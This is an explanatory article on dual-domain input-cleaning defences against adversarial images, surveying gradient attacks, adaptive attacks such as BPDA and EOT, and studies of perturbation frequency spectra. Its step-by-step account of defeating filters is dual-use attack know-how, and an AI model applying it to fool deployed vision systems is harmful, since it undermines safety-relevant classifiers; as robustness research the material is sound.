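# Defences against adversarial images that combine spatial and frequency-domain processing

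## Adversarial images, image frequencies and the idea of filtering in two domains

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make an image classifier mislabel it. The alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "washer" or "sled dog".

Defences broadly either change the classifier or clean its input. Adversarial training changes the classifier by generating altered pictures during training and teaching the network to label them correctly. Input cleaning leaves the classifier as it is and processes every incoming picture first to try to remove the alteration. Dual-domain defences, published since 2018, are a form of input cleaning that treats the picture both as a grid of pixels (the spatial domain) and as a sum of patterns from coarse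 to fine (the frequency domain). How well they work depends largely on what the testers allow the attacker to know, so this section describes the attacks before the filters.

### Perturbations, budgets and accuracy

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Here x denotes this list, with every number scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and y denotes the correct label. An adversarial perturbation is a second list δ of the same length, chosen so that the classifier labels x correctly but x + δ incorrectly. Without a limit on δ, the attacker could swap in another picture, so every test fixes a way of measuring the size of δ and a maximum size ε, called the perturbation budget.

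The size of δ is commonly measured in two ways. The l-infinity size is the largest change to any single number. The l2 size is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the picture by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. An l2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single value by half its range, or spread many smaller changes over the whole picture. Results under one budget are a poor guide to results under the other, because changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an l2 size of about 1.74, more than three times a budget of 0.5. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that neither measure tracks human perception perfectly. On ImageNet, a test set of larger photographs in a thousand classes, they could make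 a network err by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain why such small changes suffice, using the simple case of a classifier that only computes a weighted sum of the pixel values. If the attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude m, the sum grows by εmn. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. Random noise of the same strength changes the sum much less, because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

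This matters for input cleaning because classical denoising methods assume that noise is independent of the image and of whatever system will process it. An adversarial perturbation may look like noise, but the attacker has computed it from the classifier so that every part of it shifts the classifier's output in the same direction.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Both matter for a cleaning defence because the operator doesn't know which pictures carry a perturbation and has to clean all of them. In *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) found that one such cleaner reduced clean accuracy by an average of 8.62% on a common network. Published robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack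 may succeed on pictures where the tested attack failed.

### How the standard attacks compute a perturbation

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss. The loss L(x, y) is a number that is large when the classifier does badly on picture x with correct label y. Its gradient with respect to x gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would increase the loss. Developers routinely use gradients to adjust a network's weights, but an attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture.

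The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow et al. does this once. It sets δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), which moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. With a budget of 0.25, this step raised a network's test error on handwritten digits from about 1% to 89.4%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that returns the picture to the permitted set. For an l-infinity budget, the projection clips each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. For an l2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks δ whenever it grows longer than ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start the loop from a random point within the budget,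 then repeat it from others. They ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of several test pictures and found that the final losses were close together. They therefore conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better than PGD, which is why PGD results became standard in robustness tables.

The basic iterative method (BIM) is closely related. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, start from the unaltered picture, change each pixel value by one brightness level per step, and clip after every step. For a budget of 16 levels, they use 20 steps.

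MI-FGSM, described by Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, adds momentum to the same loop. It keeps a running direction g, updates it as gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁, and steps along the sign of g. With μ = 0 the method is plain BIM. The momentum is meant to improve transfer, which is success against a network other than the one used to compute the perturbation. Perturbations computed on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 in 28.2% of cases with FGSM, 22.8% with the iterative version and 48.8% with momentum, although both iterative methods fooled Inception v3 itself every time. Dong's group attribute the lower transfer rate of the plain iterative version to a kind of overfitting, in which the perturbation suits one network too closely. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reports that adapting the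 step to the accumulated gradients raises the average transfer rate of MI-FGSM and of one of its strongest successors.

The attack of Carlini and Wagner, usually written C&W, turns the problem around. It looks for the smallest perturbation that works and has no fixed budget. In the l2 version the attacker minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( largest other score − score of t, −κ )

where t is the wrong label the attacker wants and the scores are the network's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. The constant c balances smallness against success, and the attacker finds it by repeated search. The parameter κ sets how clearly t must win. Carlini and Wagner developed the attack against defensive distillation, a training method that had appeared to cut the success of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their own attacks succeeded on every picture.

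When κ = 0, the C&W search only requires the wrong label's score to match the highest score among the other labels, so the adversarial image ends up barely across the boundary between two labels. Almost any disturbance can then push it back, even one that removes very little of the perturbation. High accuracy on C&W images computed without regard to the filter is therefore weak evidence that the filter works, at least when κ = 0.

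AutoAttack is a fixed battery of attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled it because authors of defences kept choosing step sizes and losses under which PGD fails. It contains:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm with a loss that does not go flat when the network is very confident, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn;
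- FAB, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients at all.

AutoAttack runs four different attacks on each image and counts the image as correctly classified only if all four fail. It uses different attacks because a network can resist one and fail against another. In Croce and Hein's test, one CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack and 0.00% under the second. Across 49 networks from published defence papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported in every case but one, and in 13 cases the difference exceeded ten percentage points.

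### What the attacker knows

An oblivious attacker computes the perturbation on the classifier without the filter. The tester then filters the altered pictures and counts how often this restores the correct label. Kurakin et al. had already defined a similar measure, the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial pictures that no longer fool the network after a transformation. They printed the pictures and photographed the prints, and a large fraction of the perturbations survived even though the attacker had not tried to make them robust.

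A transfer attacker does not have the target's weights, so it computes perturbations on a substitute network. In practice this attacker is weaker. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and his colleagues trained kept 64% accuracy against transferred perturbations and 46% against perturbations computed on the network itself. An oblivious attack can also be seen as a transfer attack, from the bare classifier to the classifier with a filter in front. The overfitting that Dong's group describe should then weaken this attack too, and may explain some of a filter's apparent success.

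An adaptive white-box attacker knows the whole system and optimises against all of it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, specify that the attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the defence and the distribution of any random choices, but not the particular draws made at test time. They consider attempting such an attack a necessary part of any defence proposal. All of these defences are described in public papers, so a filter that works only while the attacker is unaware of it protects nobody.

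An attacker can run PGD or AutoAttack on the bare classifier, on a substitute model, or on the filter and classifier together, and the resulting robust accuracies may differ by dozens of percentage points. A table that gives only "PGD, 8/255" is therefore incomplete, because it does not show which of these was attacked.

### Attacking a filter that has no usable gradient

An adaptive attacker needs the gradient of the whole chain, f(g(x)), where g is the filter and f the classifier. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives cropping and rescaling as examples of filters that are differentiable. The attacker can treat such a filter and the network as one larger network, so the defence achieves nothing. JPEG compression is different because it rounds numbers to integers. The gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so PGD cannot use it to find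 a perturbation that fools the system, even though one still exists.

Athalye and his co-authors deal with this by backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real filter forwards and, when computing the gradient, puts a smooth stand-in in its place. A cleaning filter returns something close to its input, g(x) ≈ x, so the simplest stand-in is the identity, whose derivative is 1. The gradient then becomes

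∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x)

In practice, the attacker filters the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered image, and applies that gradient to the unfiltered one. Each step is slightly inaccurate, and the attack may need more steps than usual, but the errors tend to average out over many steps. The attacker must replace the filter with an approximation only on the backward pass. When Athalye's team also used the approximation on the forward pass, the attack became much weaker or stopped working.

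Random filters also hinder the attacker. They change the picture differently on each run, so the gradient from one run reflects a single random draw, and the next draw may undo the attack. To address this, the attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT), drawing the random transformation several times, averaging the gradients, and stepping along the average. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced EOT to make printed pictures and solid objects that stay adversarial when the viewpoint changes. Croce and Hein use 20 draws per step for random defences. If a filter is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker needs to use BPDA inside EOT.

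Athalye's team examined nine defences from a single conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on broken gradients. They defeated six of the seven completely and one in part. Several of these defences cleaned the input image. BPDA, with the identity as stand-in, defeated JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of brightness levels. Both techniques were needed to defeat the same paper's two more elaborate transformations, one of which rebuilt the picture from patches of clean photographs. The best of that group had kept over 60% accuracy in its original evaluation but dropped to 0% under attack. Accuracy with random resizing and padding fell from 32.8% to 0.0%.

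A reader can check for some warning signs without rerunning any experiments. An attacker with full knowledge can always do what a less informed one does, so a white-box attack that does worse than a transfer attack suggests a gradient problem. One of the nine defences had a claimed accuracy of 80% under white-box attack, but perturbations transferred from another network reduced it to 67%. A one-step attack that beats an iterative one is equally suspicious, as is accuracy that stays above zero however large the perturbation budget.

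### Three ways of splitting an image into frequencies

The Fourier transform writes a picture of M × N pixels as a sum of waves that each extend across the whole picture. For the wave with u cycles in one direction and v in the other, the coefficient is

F(u, v) = Σ x(m, n) · exp(−2πi(um/M + vn/N))

with the sum running over all pixel positions (m, n). Each coefficient is a complex number, A · exp(iφ). The amplitude A is the strength of the wave, and the phase φ fixes where its crests lie. If one slides the picture sideways (wrapping it round at the edge), all amplitudes stay the same and only the phases change. Phase carries much of what makes a scene recognisable: a picture rebuilt from the amplitudes of one photograph and the phases of another generally looks like the one that supplied the phases. Low frequencies, with small u and v, hold broad areas of light and dark. High frequencies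 hold edges, texture and grain.

A designer filtering in the frequency domain needs to know which frequencies the perturbation occupies, and these can differ between networks. Amerehi and Healy found distortion mostly at high frequencies for one network and at middle to low frequencies for two others.

A JPEG encoder separates brightness from colour, cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and applies a cosine transform to each block. The transform compares the block with 64 patterns of the form cos((2i+1)uπ/16) · cos((2j+1)vπ/16), where i and j count positions inside the block and u and v run from 0 to 7. This gives 64 real coefficients per block, with no separate phase. The coefficient for u = v = 0 is proportional to the block's mean. The encoder divides each coefficient by an entry in a fixed table and rounds to the nearest integer, and the decoder multiplies the result by the same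 entry. In the standard brightness table, the divisor is 16 for the mean and 99 for the finest pattern. A finest-pattern coefficient of 40 becomes 40/99, which rounds to 0, but a coefficient of 60 rounds to 1 and is decoded as 99. Rounding can therefore enlarge fine detail as well as remove it.

The Haar wavelet transform works on blocks of 2 × 2. For a block with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the orthonormal version is

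- coarse: (a + b + c + d)/2
- left–right detail: (a − b + c − d)/2
- top–bottom detail: (a + b − c − d)/2
- diagonal detail: (a − b − c + d)/2

The coarse values of all blocks form a half-size copy of the picture, called the LL sub-band. The three kinds of detail form three more sub-bands, LH, HL and HH. HH holds the diagonal detail, but authors and software differ on which of the other two is called LH. These four sub-bands make up one level of the transform, and a second level repeats the procedure on LL.

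An orthonormal transform preserves squared length, so the squared changes to the pixels add up to the same total as the squared changes to the coefficients. An l2 budget is therefore the same in both domains, but an l-infinity budget is not, because four pixel changes of size 4 can combine into a change of 8 in one Haar coefficient.

### Thresholding a single block

Wavelet denoising removes small detail coefficients. Natural pictures have a few large detail coefficients, at edges, and many small ones, while noise spreads thinly over all of them, so removing the small ones should remove more noise than picture. Hard thresholding at t sets a coefficient to zero if its magnitude is at most t and otherwise keeps it unchanged. Soft thresholding also moves the remaining coefficients towards zero by t, so that w becomes sign(w) · max(|w| − t, 0). Filters normally leave the coarse coefficients unchanged.

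A 2×2 block with pixel values 100 and 102 in the top row and 98 and 104 in the bottom row, on a scale from 0 to 255, has Haar coefficients 202, −4, 0 and 2. An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 4 could add a checkerboard, with +4 and −4 in the top row and −4 and +4 in the bottom row. This changes only the diagonal coefficient, from 2 to 10. Adding +4 to all four pixels instead changes only the coarse coefficient, from 202 to 210. Both perturbations have the same size under either measure. The table shows the effect of thresholding at 8 on each, with squared errors relative to the original block.

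| Block | Coarse | Left–right | Top–bottom | Diagonal | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 202 | −4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Original, soft threshold | 202 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Checkerboard added | 202 | −4 | 0 | 10 | 64 |
| Checkerboard, soft threshold | 202 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| Checkerboard, hard threshold | 202 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Uniform +4 added | 210 | −4 | 0 | 2 | 64 |
| Uniform +4, soft threshold | 210 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84 |

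Soft thresholding returns the diagonal coefficient to exactly 2 only because the perturbation happens to equal the threshold in this example. It also erases the genuine left–right detail of −4, so the squared error falls from 64 to 16 rather than to 0. Hard thresholding does worse than no filter in this block because it keeps the perturbed coefficient unchanged and erases the genuine detail. The second row of the table shows that filtering also damages clean images, since an unperturbed block comes out flat, with every pixel at 101.

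The filter leaves the uniform change intact. The attacker raised the block's mean from 101 to 105, and it is still 105 after filtering. An attacker who knows the filter can use this, because the classifier receives only the filtered block, so the change matters only as far as it survives filtering. The squared difference between the filtered clean block and the filtered altered block is 4 for the checkerboard and 64, the entire budget, for the uniform shift. An adaptive attack through a detail threshold should therefore move towards coarse changes, to the extent that the classifier is sensitive to them. A test with an oblivious attacker will not reveal this shift.

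### Combining pixels and frequencies

A purely spatial filter works from the values around each pixel. A common example is the 3 × 3 median filter, which replaces each value with the median of itself and its eight neighbours. It removes a single corrupted pixel in a smooth area because the odd value is never the median. But it leaves a checkerboard on a flat background unchanged, because every 3 × 3 window contains five values equal to the centre's and four of the other value. In the Haar transform, the same checkerboard occupies a single coefficient per block, which makes it easy to find.

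A frequency filter is poorly suited to removing changes confined to a few pixels. A change to one pixel has the same amplitude at every Fourier frequency, so a filter that discards the high frequencies removes only part of the change and smears the rest over neighbouring pixels. It also softens every edge in the picture, including those in places the attacker never touched, because each Fourier coefficient describes the whole picture and cannot be filtered in one place alone. Block cosine and wavelet transforms reduce this limitation because each of their coefficients corresponds to a known region of the picture. Defences that filter wavelet coefficients use this location information.

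Spatial and frequency-domain filtering overlap. Blurring an image with fixed weights is equivalent to multiplying its Fourier coefficients by fixed factors, so adding a plain blur to a Fourier filter does not add a new kind of operation. A spatial step does something that fixed Fourier factors cannot when it depends on content or position, as with a median filter or a rule that treats the main object differently from the background.

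A defence can apply the two kinds of processing in sequence, with a pixel operation followed by a frequency operation or the reverse. This is easy to build from existing parts and often needs no training. However, the second step receives only the first step's output, so it cannot recover detail that the first step removed.

In a parallel design, one branch processes the input image's pixels, another processes its frequency coefficients, and a later stage merges their outputs. Because both branches start from the same input, any distortion one introduces doesn't affect the other's processing. However, the branches must be weighted, which usually requires training a network on pairs of clean and altered images. The network may learn to undo the attacks in the training set but few others.

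The remaining possibility is to alternate between the two domains within an iterative reconstruction, correcting the picture in both over many rounds. In each round, a generative model, which is trained to produce realistic pictures, might propose new pixel values, after which a frequency step restores the coarse content of the input. This is the natural form for purification, where a generative model reconstructs the input before classification. Unlike thresholds and medians, such a model can use what it has learned about how clean pictures look. The designer must still choose which part of the input the frequency step restores. If it restores the coarse part, it also restores any coarse perturbation, such as the uniform shift above.

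The choice also affects how hard the defence is to test. An attacker can use BPDA against a short sequence of simple filters, with the identity function standing in for them on the backward pass, which takes little more computation than an ordinary PGD attack. Parallel networks are normally differentiable from end to end, so the attacker needs no stand-in unless the designer has added rounding or thresholds. Iterative reconstruction is harder to test. Backpropagation through many rounds takes a lot of memory and time, and the gradients can vanish or explode. Most such systems also draw fresh random noise in each round, so EOT multiplies the computation again. This difficulty is easy to mistake for robustness. The developers of PixelDefend, an early purifier that rebuilt pictures pixel by pixel, claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed an end-to-end attack as impractical. Athalye and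 his co-authors approximated the gradient with BPDA and reduced the accuracy to 9%.

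## Where adversarial perturbations lie in the frequency spectrum

Most dual-domain defences remove or rebuild the high frequencies of an image and leave the low ones largely alone. Their designers justify this by claiming that adversarial perturbations damage high frequencies most. *MANI-Pure* (2025), which describes a purification system, reports that perturbations concentrate in the high-frequency bands, and *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports that damage to both amplitude and phase rises roughly steadily with frequency. In some other measurements, however, perturbations are spread evenly over the spectrum or lie mostly at low frequencies. The result depends on the dataset, the network, its training and the method of measurement.

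### Measuring the spectrum of a perturbation

The usual procedure is to take the Fourier transforms of the clean and attacked images, subtract one from the other, and record the magnitude of the difference at each frequency. Because the Fourier transform is linear, this is equivalent to transforming the perturbation δ directly. Averaging the magnitudes over many images, and then within rings around zero frequency, gives a curve of perturbation magnitude against spatial frequency.

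Outer rings contain more coefficients than inner ones, so an outer ring can have a lower average energy per coefficient than an inner ring but more energy in total. In a 32 × 32 picture, only about 200 of the 1,024 coefficients lie within a distance of 8 from zero frequency. Random pixel noise has the same average strength at every frequency, so about four fifths of its energy falls beyond that distance. Saying that most of a perturbation's energy is high-frequency therefore means little without the figure for random noise. *TESSER* (2025), which describes an attack designed to transfer between networks, reports that the high-frequency share of its perturbations falls to about 45–47% when the attack enforces smoothness, though that figure depends on where the low-frequency band ends.

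A larger disagreement comes from whether the perturbation is measured in absolute terms or relative to the clean picture. In natural photographs, amplitude falls roughly in inverse proportion to frequency. Suppose a clean picture has amplitude 100 at frequency 1 and amplitude 5 at frequency 20, and the perturbation has amplitude 1 at both. The perturbation is flat in absolute terms, but it is 1% of the picture's amplitude at frequency 1 and 20% at frequency 20, so a plot of the ratio rises steeply towards high frequencies.

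Both measurements are correct. The absolute one shows how the attacker distributed the perturbation across frequencies, while the relative one is more relevant to denoising. For noise that is independent of the picture, the best linear denoiser is the Wiener filter, which multiplies each component by S/(S + N), where S and N are the average energies of the picture and the noise at that frequency. In the example, it keeps 99.99% of the coarse component and about 96% of the fine one. It attenuates high frequencies more because the picture has less energy there, even though the noise is no stronger.

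Comparing amplitudes alone can also miss changes in phase. If a coefficient changes from 10 to 10i, both amplitudes are 10 and their ratio is 1, although the difference between the two numbers has magnitude 14.1.

None of these quantities measures the effect on the classifier. A weak component may change the label while a strong one does not, so several studies filter the perturbation, or restrict the attack to one band, and then count the classifier's errors.

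### Early measurements on CIFAR-10

Much of the support for the high-frequency explanation came from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They split CIFAR-10 pictures into low-frequency and high-frequency parts and showed them to a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. In eight examples they selected, the network correctly labelled the high-frequency part, in which a person can barely see anything, but mislabelled the low-frequency part, which looks almost like the original.

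From this they hypothesised that if a network relies on detail people cannot see, an attacker can alter that detail unnoticed. They did not measure the spectrum of any perturbation, and other results in the same paper show how much low frequencies matter to a classifier. A network trained only on the frequencies within radius 8 reached 71.5% accuracy on ordinary test images, while one trained only on the remaining frequencies reached 9.2%, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

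Wang and colleagues also tried to make a trained network less sensitive to fine detail by smoothing the filters in its first layer, adding to each weight a multiple of its neighbours. At the strongest setting, accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.03 rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. An adversarially trained network reached 40.3% accuracy under the same attack, with 70.7% clean accuracy. The small gain from smoothing suggests that sensitivity to fine detail does not account for most of the network's vulnerability.

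A month later, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured the spectrum of adversarial perturbations directly in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They ran PGD against a Wide ResNet, a broader relative of ResNet-18, on the CIFAR-10 test images and averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. For an ordinarily trained network, the average spectrum was uniform. They describe these perturbations as more high-frequency, but they mean relative to natural images, not that the perturbations are concentrated at high frequencies.

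For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies and their spectrum resembled that of natural images. The perturbation then no longer stands out from the image at any particular frequency, so the assumption that perturbations are high-frequency does not hold even relative to the image's own spectrum.

Yin and colleagues also tested each frequency separately. They added a single wave of fixed l2 size to a picture, without optimising it against the network, and recorded the error rate for every possible wave. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies, which shows that its weakness extends well below the finest detail. These perturbations were not small, since the waves had an l2 size of 4, more than twice what an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues concluded that an attacker who searched the low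 frequencies would easily find errors there, and that defences which remove high-frequency content, such as JPEG compression, should not be expected to withstand worst-case perturbations.

### Differences between datasets

The early work relied heavily on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the analysis on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller set derived from it. They attacked ResNet-18 networks with PGD, using l-infinity budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the other two. They then applied a cosine transform to the gradient of the network's highest output score with respect to the perturbation.

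In networks trained normally on CIFAR-10, the gradient was strongest at high frequencies. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, it was strongest at low to middle frequencies even before adversarial training, which concentrated it further. The pattern was the same with VGG-16, an older convolutional design, and with l2 attacks. The larger images were also resized to check that image size alone did not explain the difference between datasets.

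This measurement describes the network's sensitivity and is only an indirect guide to the perturbation itself. An l-infinity attack uses only the signs of the gradient's values, and taking signs adds high frequencies. If the gradient varies across a picture as one slow cosine wave, its sign is a square wave. About 81% of a square wave's energy is at the original frequency, and the rest is at odd multiples of it (three, five, seven and so on). Some of the fine grain in FGSM and PGD perturbations therefore comes from the l-infinity budget. Maiya and colleagues note the same leakage in their band-limited l-infinity attacks, whereas their l2 attacks stay within the chosen band.

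Their second test avoids part of this difficulty by measuring how accurate the networks remained when they restricted the attack to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks did more damage to ordinary networks and low-frequency attacks did more damage to adversarially trained ones. The other two datasets showed no such reversal, and adversarial training improved accuracy across the spectrum.

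The datasets also differ in how much the classifier depends on coarse, low-frequency content. When Maiya and colleagues randomly removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy on unperturbed images fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. A network that relies more on coarse content is plausibly easier to attack through it.

*Rethinking Adversarial Examples Exploiting Frequency-Based Analysis* reaches a similar conclusion from Fourier transforms of successful perturbations, whose frequency characteristics also varied between datasets. A frequency cutoff chosen on CIFAR-10 should not be used on larger photographs without a new measurement.

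Maiya and colleagues also object to the common argument that perturbations must be high-frequency because blurring or JPEG compression restores the correct label. Testing this properly would require removing the low frequencies instead and checking whether the label returns. But the low frequencies carry much of the information about the label, so accuracy falls whether or not they contain the perturbation. A filter's success against an existing attack shows little more than that the removed part mattered to that attack.

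### Differences between networks

Changing a single layer of a network can move the damage done by adversarial perturbations from one end of the frequency spectrum to the other. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain* (Liao, Yeh and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. In one version, the first layer computes a fixed cosine transform on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, as JPEG does, while in the other, a first layer of the same size learns its filters.

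They attacked the images with PGD at a budget of 0.01, then reconstructed each one in two ways. One reconstruction used only the lowest-frequency coefficient of each block, which gives the block's mean, and the other used the remaining 63. The table shows the accuracy on each reconstruction, with the drop calculated from the published figures.

| First layer | Reconstruction | Clean | Attacked | Drop in points |
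|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cosine transform | Block means | 54.6% | 39.9% | 14.7 |
| Fixed cosine transform | Everything else | 25.8% | 20.3% | 5.5 |
| Learned filters | Block means | 49.0% | 45.2% | 3.8 |
| Learned filters | Everything else | 42.9% | 14.3% | 28.6 |

Liao and colleagues infer that the harm comes mainly from high frequencies, because both networks are less accurate on the attacked detail than on the attacked block means. However, the network with the fixed transform already did poorly on clean detail. Its accuracy drops more between clean and attacked images on the block means than on the detail, while the accuracy of the network with learned filters drops far more on the detail. As a proportion of clean accuracy, the fixed-transform network's losses are closer, at 27% on block means and 21% on detail, but the figures still do not support the general claim that attacks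 act through high frequencies.

The fixed transform made the network harder to attack in this test. Substituting only the 3 lowest-frequency filters of the 192 fixed ones into the learned layer raised accuracy under PGD from 5.8% to 26.4%. Substituting the highest-frequency quarter raised it to only 10.1%.

Unlike convolutional networks, vision transformers cut a picture into patches and let every patch influence how every other one is processed, so they can use broad structure from the first layer. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two families in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and the attacks FGSM, PGD, C&W and AutoAttack. They passed clean and attacked pictures through a low-pass filter, which keeps only frequencies below a cutoff, and raised the cutoff step by step.

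Convolutional networks were almost as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones at low cutoffs, but the gap grew as middle and high frequencies were included. Transformers already showed a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points at low cutoffs, and it widened quickly. Adversarially trained networks also showed differences at low and middle frequencies. Chen and colleagues also swapped frequency bands between clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. Middle and high frequencies from the attacked images did the most harm to an ordinary ResNet-18, while low and middle frequencies did the most harm to an adversarially trained one.

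In a low-pass test, a cutoff near zero leaves both the clean and the attacked image almost featureless, so accuracy on them must be similar, while removing the filter restores the attack's full effect. Any successful attack must therefore open an accuracy gap as the cutoff rises, and the useful information is the cutoff at which it opens.

The same experiment tested a simple filter against an oblivious attacker, one who does not account for the filter. On CIFAR-10, PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced the accuracy of ordinary convolutional networks to 0%. As the filter's cutoff rose from zero, accuracy on the attacked images climbed to about 40% and then fell back to zero. Chen and colleagues write that filtering out these frequencies can effectively alleviate the vulnerability. Filtering did restore many correct labels, but even the best cutoff left more than half of the images misclassified.

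The amplitude spectra appear to support the premise that perturbations lie mainly at high frequencies more than the accuracy tests do. Averaged over 1,000 pictures, the log ratio of attacked to clean amplitude was largest at high frequencies for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. However, clean pictures have little energy at high frequencies, so even a small perturbation there can produce a large ratio. Compared with perturbations made for ordinary networks, those made for the adversarially trained network raised the ratio less at high frequencies and more at low and middle ones.

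Two other studies of transformers give different results. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) attacked ImageNet networks by changing the phases of Fourier coefficients. The resulting image changes were concentrated at high frequencies for ResNet50 and at low frequencies for the other networks they show. Confining the phase changes to the highest frequency band made the attack more effective against ResNet50 and much less effective against a standard vision transformer.

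*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) used DeepFool, an attack designed to find the smallest change that moves an image across a decision boundary. The perturbations for a vision transformer covered almost the whole frequency spectrum, a wider range than those for ResNet-50.

Differences between the attacks probably explain part of the disagreement. Shifting the phase of a component with amplitude A by an angle θ changes the component by 2A · |sin(θ/2)|, so the same shift produces a much larger change at low frequencies, where natural images have large amplitudes. This biases phase attacks towards low frequencies in a way that pixel attacks are not. The difference between networks under the same attack is better evidence than where in the spectrum the change falls, and here that difference agrees with the one Chen and colleagues found.

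Printed attacks differ because they cover part of a scene with a visible pattern, and their change to each pixel need not be small. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) took wavelet transforms of patches and clothing textures that hide people from an object detector. Both had larger coefficients than ordinary image patches in the five finest of six levels. They still expect that high-frequency denoising would not remove such patterns, because the patterns also contain large blocks of colour, and this coarse structure would survive the filter.

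### What a filter can and cannot rely on

These measurements support the premise only in some cases. When an attacker computes a perturbation on an ordinary convolutional network without accounting for the filter, much of the perturbation's effect often lies in middle and high frequencies, particularly on CIFAR-10. Removing those frequencies can restore some correct labels. The same filter may remove less of the effect for transformers, adversarially trained networks and larger photographs.

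A filter is secure against an informed attacker only if every effective perturbation must use the frequencies that the filter removes. A measured spectrum cannot establish this. PGD returns one perturbation for each starting point, chosen to raise the loss of a particular network under a particular budget. Many other perturbations may also work, but the attacker had no reason to look for them while the first one succeeded. Yin and colleagues observe that the statistics of perturbations depend on how the attacker constructs them.

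If a defence applies a linear low-pass filter P to an image x with perturbation δ, the classifier receives P(x + δ) = Px + Pδ, so the perturbation can affect the label only through Pδ. An attacker who knows P can put the whole perturbation budget into the frequencies that P keeps, just as the uniform shift passed through the wavelet threshold unchanged.

For a small l2 perturbation of size ε, the largest rise in the loss is about ε‖g‖, where g is the gradient. If the attacker must stay within the band that the filter P keeps, the largest rise is about ε‖Pg‖. Suppose 80% of the energy of g lies in the high frequencies that P removes. Then ‖Pg‖ = √0.2‖g‖, so an attacker who knows about the filter keeps about 45% of the original effect with the same budget, and could regain all of it with a budget 2.2 times as large. A spectral plot of the unrestricted perturbation, which follows g, would show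 80% of its energy in the removed band and could make the filter look more effective than it is.

The calculation cannot predict robust accuracy, because it assumes that the gradient hardly changes over the perturbation or between the filtered and unfiltered picture. It does show that the attack loses much less effectiveness than the 80% in the plot suggests. The proportions are the same for an evenly spread gradient on a CIFAR-10 picture if the filter keeps only the disc of radius 8 described earlier. Even such a severe filter would leave the attacker with almost half the effect, and it would also blur every clean picture.

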